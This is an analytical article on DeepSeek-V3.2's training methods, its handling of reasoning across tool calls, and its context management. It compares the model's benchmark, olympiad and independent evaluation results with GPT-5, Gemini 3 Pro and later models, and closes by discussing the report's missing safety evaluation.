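DeepSeek goes further and treats V3.2's scores on tool benchmarks as proof that its reasoning generalises, since RL training did not include the benchmarks' environments or tools. But an unseen environment can resemble the training data. Some of the benchmarks involve shops and airlines, which are obvious subjects for synthetic tasks, and DeepSeek doesn't measure how similar its environments are to the benchmarks. The synthetic-only experiment is better evidence of transfer than the final model's scores, which also reflect fine-tuning and the other RL. However, the experiment doesn't show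 how much of V3.2's final performance comes from the 5% of tasks that are fully synthetic.

### Reasoning between tool calls

V3.2 is the first DeepSeek model that reasons while it uses tools. DeepSeek started with examples of reasoning without tools and tool use without reasoning, but none that combined the two. It addressed this with a "cold start", a stage before RL that relied on system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

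The prompt for reasoning examples told the model to think in a marked block before answering. The prompt for tool examples listed the tools and the format for calling them. DeepSeek then wrote a combined prompt, which allowed the model to run Python up to 20 times within its reasoning and told it to stop calling tools before presenting the answer. DeepSeek concedes that the model didn't follow this pattern reliably. But occasional success was enough, because RL could then reward the attempts that worked.

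DeepSeek also had to decide how long to keep the model's reasoning in the context. R1 discarded it as soon as the next round of messages arrived. Under that rule, an agent would have to reason through the whole problem again after every tool call, because each tool result starts a new round. V3.2 keeps its reasoning when tool results arrive and discards it only when the user sends a new message. Even then, the tool calls and their results stay in the context.

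The rule depends on how the surrounding software labels messages. Some agent frameworks, such as Roo Code and Terminus, send tool results to the model as user messages, so each result triggers the deletion. DeepSeek recommends non-thinking mode for these frameworks.

DeepSeek compared the two modes on seven agent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Non-thinking | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | +11.5 |
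| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | +9.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | +9.3 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | +7.3 |
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | +3.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 | +1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | +1.0 |

DeepSeek describes non-thinking mode as slightly worse, which is fair for software repair. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a one-point difference is five tasks and could easily be chance. But on MCP-Mark, thinking raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier reasoning from the effect of thinking as a whole. Measuring that would require a third version that reasons before each tool call and then discards the reasoning, and DeepSeek reports no such test.

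Other developers have run this kind of test, with mixed results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping earlier reasoning, especially in deep search and software engineering, and *DeepTool* (2026) found gains on all seven of its benchmarks. MiniMax designed its model to work with earlier reasoning in its context, so part of its gain may only show that the model does worse in a setting it wasn't designed for. But in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning did not lower the average score on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, and cut the total input by about 63%.

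A small experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, suggests why the results vary. Their agent had to move files without touching locked ones, while background events kept changing which files were locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves and deletions hit a locked file. With fresh reasoning at every step, the rate was 1.4–2.3%, whether or not the earlier reasoning stayed in the context. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. This fits DeepSeek's case for keeping earlier reasoning in long tasks. The experiment also suggests that most of the benefit in the table above could come from thinking at each step.

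### What V4 keeps

DeepSeek changed the rule for V4, which keeps all its reasoning for the whole conversation when tools are available, even after new user messages. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that V3.2 had to rebuild its understanding of a problem whenever the user wrote again, and that V4's larger context window has room for the old reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide requires developers who use tools to send the reasoning back with every later request. V4 still discards old reasoning in ordinary chat, and the problem with frameworks such as Terminus remains.

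Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared essentially these two rules on eight other open models in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. The researchers always kept the reasoning from the current round of tool calls, and either kept or deleted the reasoning from earlier user turns. On multi-turn tasks from BFCL, deletion cut the success rate of Baichuan-M2-32B from 51.8% to 0.5% and that of GLM-Z1-9B from 19.2% to 2.7%. Five models changed by about three points or less. The eighth, a 14B model distilled from R1, improved from 0.9% to 4.9%.

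Model size didn't explain the differences, but training may. The three Qwen3 models in the test performed hardly any worse without earlier reasoning. Qwen3's standard chat format already removes it, so these models may have learned to do without it. If so, V3.2 probably performed reasonably well under its own rule, and V4's rule would help most in a model that DeepSeek trained to use it. The evidence for Qwen3 is mixed, however, since *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 3–5% on BFCL when the 4B and 8B models kept their earlier reasoning.

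*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) provides some support for V4's different treatment of ordinary chat. In its tests, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's earlier reasoning lowered the model's average result in three of four kinds of conversation and raised it in the other.

### When the context window fills up

Keeping reasoning also fills the context window faster, and V3.2's web searches often exceeded it. DeepSeek therefore used BrowseComp to test several ways of freeing space once the window was 80% full, at about 102,000 tokens.

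Without any such method, V3.2 scored 51.4. When the model summarised its work and continued from the summary, the score rose to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps per question. Discarding the whole history of tool calls and starting again scored 67.6. DeepSeek got a comparable score by running many independent attempts and choosing the one with the fewest steps, but this took far more steps in total.

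*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions. The model scored 43.5 without context management, 48.5 with summaries and 58.0 with a full restart. Sampling error on 200 questions could explain the gain from summaries but not the gain from restarting, which is close to the one DeepSeek reported.

Feng and colleagues explain why throwing away everything the agent has learned can help by splitting success into two factors, the probability that the agent reaches an answer and the probability that the answer is correct once it does. They found that answers tend to be less accurate when the agent has a long history in its context. A restart clears the context, and although each attempt is shorter and less likely to reach an answer, the agent gets several attempts. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of reaching an answer, five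 attempts would give an 83% chance of reaching at least one.

Restarting also helps other models. In the same study, it raised OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 39.5 to 50.5 on BrowseComp. *GLM-5* (2026) improves on the method by also hiding all but the five most recent tool results, and reports a score of 75.9. V3.2's score of 67.6 therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the model, and the fair comparison is with rivals that use a similar procedure and number of steps.

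The benefit of restarting also depends on the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Feng and colleagues found that V3.2 scored slightly higher with summaries (43.5) than with restarts (42.0). *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, with both restarts and a check of the answer before submission. Together, these raised its score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp but by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%, on LoHoSearch's own questions, which require longer searches. Restarting helps less when a question needs more work than the agent can fit into one attempt.

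## Benchmark comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

The table shows most of the benchmark scores in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, with V3.2 in thinking mode and GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it measures | V3.2 | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 82.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
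| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Very hard expert questions | 25.1 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92.5 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad problems with short answers | 78.3 | 76.0 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 83.3 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
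| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2386 | 2537 | 2708 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing bugs in Python projects | 73.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairing bugs in several languages | 70.2 | 55.3 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line | 46.4 | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| τ²-bench | Serving simulated customers | 80.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Universe | Using real online tools | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
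| MCP-Mark | Multi-step tool use | 38.0 | 50.9 | 43.1 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Long tasks across varied tools | 35.2 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

V3.2 scores below Gemini 3 Pro on every test for which DeepSeek gives a Gemini score, by more than nine points on GPQA and more than twelve on Humanity's Last Exam.

V3.2 comes much closer to GPT-5. It beats GPT-5 on both HMMT papers and on IMOAnswerBench, and loses on the other six tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly by one to three points. GPT-5's 151-point lead on Codeforces is larger than it looks, because under the standard Elo formula GPT-5 would finish ahead of V3.2 about 70% of the time. The word "comparable" is therefore fair for mathematics and somewhat generous for science and competitive programming.

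V3.2's largest leads over GPT-5 are on agent benchmarks rather than reasoning ones. It leads by 14.9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 11.2 on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on Tool-Decathlon, but trails by 12.9 on MCP-Mark. GPT-5 was unusually weak on the three tests where V3.2 leads. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.0, 42.8 and 38.6 on them, so V3.2 leads Sonnet by only 2.2 and 3.6 points on the first two and trails it on Tool-Decathlon.

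### Speciale against Gemini 3 Pro

DeepSeek compares Speciale with Gemini on eight tests. The brackets show the average number of tokens each model wrote per problem.

| Test | Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0 (23k) | 95.0 (15k) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 99.2 (27k) | 97.5 (16k) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 94.4 (25k) | 93.3 (15k) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 (45k) | 83.3 (18k) |
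| LiveCodeBench | 88.7 (27k) | 90.7 (13k) |
| Codeforces | 2701 (77k) | 2708 (22k) |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7 (16k) | 91.9 (8k) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6 (35k) | 37.7 (15k) |

Speciale leads on four of the eight benchmarks, all in mathematics, and never by more than two points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a one-point lead is less than a third of a problem. These results support the claim that Speciale is "on a par" in mathematics, and the Codeforces ratings are practically equal. But Speciale is six to seven points behind in science and on the expert questions, too far for the claim to hold there.

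Speciale also uses 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini. The extra reasoning helps even on knowledge-heavy tests, raising the GPQA score from V3.2's 82.4 to 85.7, but Speciale remains well behind Gemini there.

### The olympiads

DeepSeek reports gold-medal results for Speciale in four competitions. In all four, the model had no tools or internet access, and each answer could be up to 128K tokens long. The methods otherwise differed considerably between competitions.

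For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the China Mathematical Olympiad, Speciale used a generate-verify-refine loop, writing, grading and revising each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached a cap on revisions. It scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, with full marks on five problems and zero on the sixth, and 102 out of 126 in the Chinese contest. DeepSeek doesn't say who marked the final proofs, which matters more for proofs than for numerical answers, but mathematicians can check the submissions it published.

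For the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), DeepSeek used Speciale to generate 500 candidate programs for each problem. It removed those that failed the sample tests or exceeded the length limit, then used V3.2-Exp to filter out responses that stated the model couldn't solve the problem. From the rest, it submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning, the maximum the rules allow. These submissions scored 492 out of 600, which would have placed tenth.

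A human contestant also gets 50 submissions per problem but can't write 500 programs first. The score therefore shows what Speciale can achieve with many attempts and a crude selection rule, and a single attempt would presumably do much worse. If each attempt were as long as Speciale's answers on Codeforces, 500 attempts at one IOI problem would take about 38 million tokens. That would cost only about $16 at the $0.42 per million output tokens that the testing company Artificial Analysis lists for V3.2 on its *DeepSeek-V3.2* page.

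The result at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, is stronger evidence of what the model can do in a few tries. Speciale generated only 32 candidate solutions per problem and solved 10 of the 12 problems, enough for second place. Seven of the ten were correct on the first submission. DeepSeek says it did not train the model specifically for the IOI or the ICPC.

DeepSeek tested Speciale on the summer's IMO and IOI problems after the contests had taken place. Solutions had been online for months by the time it released the model, and the company doesn't report checking whether they were in the training data.

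### Test conditions

Agent scores depend on the software around the model. DeepSeek ran all the models on MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark in its own environment, because its search and browser tools might differ slightly from the official ones. Outsiders can't reproduce that environment exactly. But it was the same for every model, and V3.2 scored below GPT-5 on both tests, so there is little sign that DeepSeek biased them in its own favour.

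On Terminal-Bench, V3.2 scored 46.4 in thinking mode with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent software, and 39.3 with Terminus in non-thinking mode, which DeepSeek recommends for that framework. With Claude Code in non-thinking mode, it scored 37.1, so thinking explains the higher score better than the choice of framework does. Even 39.3 is above GPT-5's 35.2, although DeepSeek doesn't say which framework GPT-5 used.

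Some smaller testing choices also affect the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, V3.2 scored 25.1 with DeepSeek's prompt and 23.9 with the official one. On τ²-bench, V3.2 played both the agent and the simulated customer. On BrowseComp, V3.2 beat GPT-5's score of 54.9 only with context management.

DeepSeek also left GPT-5.1 (released 13 November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) out of its comparison, though it included Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November). It knew about Opus 4.5, since it cites that model's system card for a method of clearing an agent's context. The omission probably does little to flatter V3.2, because both models perform about as well as GPT-5 overall. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scores 149.7, Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

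SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value for comparing strong models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, about 82 problems. Most of the faults were tests that enforced details of one solution or checked for features the task description never mentioned.

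OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, which means they had seen some of the material in training. It stopped reporting scores on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI didn't test V3.2 for this, and nobody has shown that it memorised answers. But V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are only about 16 tasks apart, far fewer than the number of faulty problems, so their ranking is very weak evidence of which model is better at these tasks.

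### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis' results broadly support DeepSeek's scores. Its *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that Moonshot's model scored 67 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2025, and that GPT-5 was the only closed model ahead of it. V3.2 scored 66 the following month.

Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page republishes Artificial Analysis's results for Speciale on individual tests. They are slightly higher than DeepSeek's own on AIME (96.7), LiveCodeBench (89.6) and GPQA (87.1), and lower on Humanity's Last Exam (26.1 compared with 30.6). This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't inflate its reasoning scores. It doesn't show that Speciale is as strong on less familiar work, and the model looks narrow. According to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale*, it scored only 29 on Artificial Analysis's broader index as of April 2026. Artificial Analysis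 (2026) gave DeepSeek's next model, V4 Pro, 52 that month.

Private benchmarks offer a better check because developers can't easily train on them, but they are harder to run on Chinese models, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page shows. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. To keep the problems secure, Epoch ran V3.2 through Fireworks, an outside hosting company. On public tests, V3.2 did as well through Fireworks as on DeepSeek's servers, but so many requests failed that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points. Epoch has since found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. FrontierMath is therefore a poor basis for ranking V3.2 against models with similar scores.

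Epoch AI's composite index, which is steadier than individual benchmarks, scores V3.2 at 146.5, GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The three confidence intervals overlap, so V3.2 could be level with GPT-5, but the best estimate puts it somewhat behind. For scale, Epoch describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The models that score closest to V3.2 include OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025.

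Zvi Mowshowitz collected mixed reports from users in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. One user found V3.2's answers often sharper and more interesting than those of Claude Opus 4.5. Another preferred V3.2's overly harsh rejection of a flawed idea to Opus's mistaken agreement with him. A third praised V3.2 for web research. On one user's mathematics benchmark, Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro and cost $1.07, compared with $20.64 for GPT-5.

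The complaints were mostly about speed and coding. One tester measured 30 to 40 tokens per second and average outputs of 20,000 tokens for V3.2 and 47,000 for Speciale. At 35 tokens per second, an average response would take nearly ten minutes from V3.2 and more than 20 from Speciale. Even an admirer reported that Speciale sometimes got stuck in loops.

Mowshowitz concluded that V3.2 was good for its price but performed worse in practice than its benchmarks suggested. He received almost no responses when he asked people about their experiences with the model, and he took this as a bad sign. This is weak evidence, because slow models get little casual use even when they are capable. He also considered a more favourable explanation for the gap, that the large American companies train more heavily for common uses. In that case, V3.2 could have about the same underlying capability as their models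 but be less useful day to day.

### What the US government tested

The two closest evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't include a score for V3.2. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, with DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1 for comparison. These results are indirect evidence about V3.2, because Kimi and V3.2 score about the same on many reasoning tests. In DeepSeek's table, Kimi trails GPT-5 by 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. In CAISI's results, both models score lower and the gap is 6.8 points. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi solved 40.0% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. V3.2 may have a similar weakness, but DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include a hacking test.

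In the second evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek reported that it matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets, but scored 46% to Opus's 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 44% to 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages.

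If V4 Pro only equals GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, the older V3.2 would probably fall below GPT-5 on them. This is an inference about a different model, and CAISI's set-up is open to objections:

- CAISI used one simple agent program for every model and capped the tokens per task. This makes the comparison uniform, but could hurt a model that works better with other software or needs more tokens.
- It estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.
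- Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI hasn't released it.

As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA. The objections could explain part of the gap on agent tasks but are unlikely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably made V4 look better than a broader set would have, and the same may well be true of V3.2.

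In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months, while CAISI estimated in May that Chinese models were about eight months behind.

### The limitations DeepSeek admits

One of three weaknesses DeepSeek names compared with closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro is that V3.2 has less world knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to less total training computation. Epoch's estimates make this plausible: 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for V3.2 and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 16 times as many. DeepSeek planned to close the gap with more pre-training, implicitly conceding that RL after pre-training can't easily replace it.

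The second weakness is token efficiency. V3.2 uses more tokens than Gemini on seven of the eight reasoning tests and still scores lower. It compares better with GPT-5, using fewer tokens on three of the eight. It would presumably have used even more tokens without the length penalty in training.

Third, V3.2 remains weaker on the most complex tasks. DeepSeek reports that the model often checked its own work repeatedly, which made its attempts so long that they exceeded the 128K context window. This happened especially in the GitHub and browser parts of MCP-Mark, and DeepSeek says it lowered the scores. Better training or context management might therefore close some of the 12.9-point gap to GPT-5 on that test, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many attempts failed this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

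### No safety evaluation

DeepSeek's report contains no safety evaluation. It has no results on whether V3.2 helps with cyberattacks or weapons, how easily users can get around its refusals, or how it behaves as an agent when unmonitored. Mowshowitz called this "deeply irresponsible", particularly because DeepSeek can't take back weights people have already downloaded. He also objected that DeepSeek didn't offer even a sentence explaining why it thought testing unnecessary.

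Two of his readers disagreed. One argued that Chinese companies don't discuss such risks in public and would probably keep any safety work secret. That is a good reason not to conclude that DeepSeek did no testing, but secret tests don't help people who have to decide whether to deploy the model. The other reader found the criticism overblown because current models pose only mundane threats, such as making hackers more effective. That threat is serious enough to measure, and CAISI showed that measuring it is practical by including hacking challenges in its evaluation of V4 Pro, which it published a week after DeepSeek released the model.
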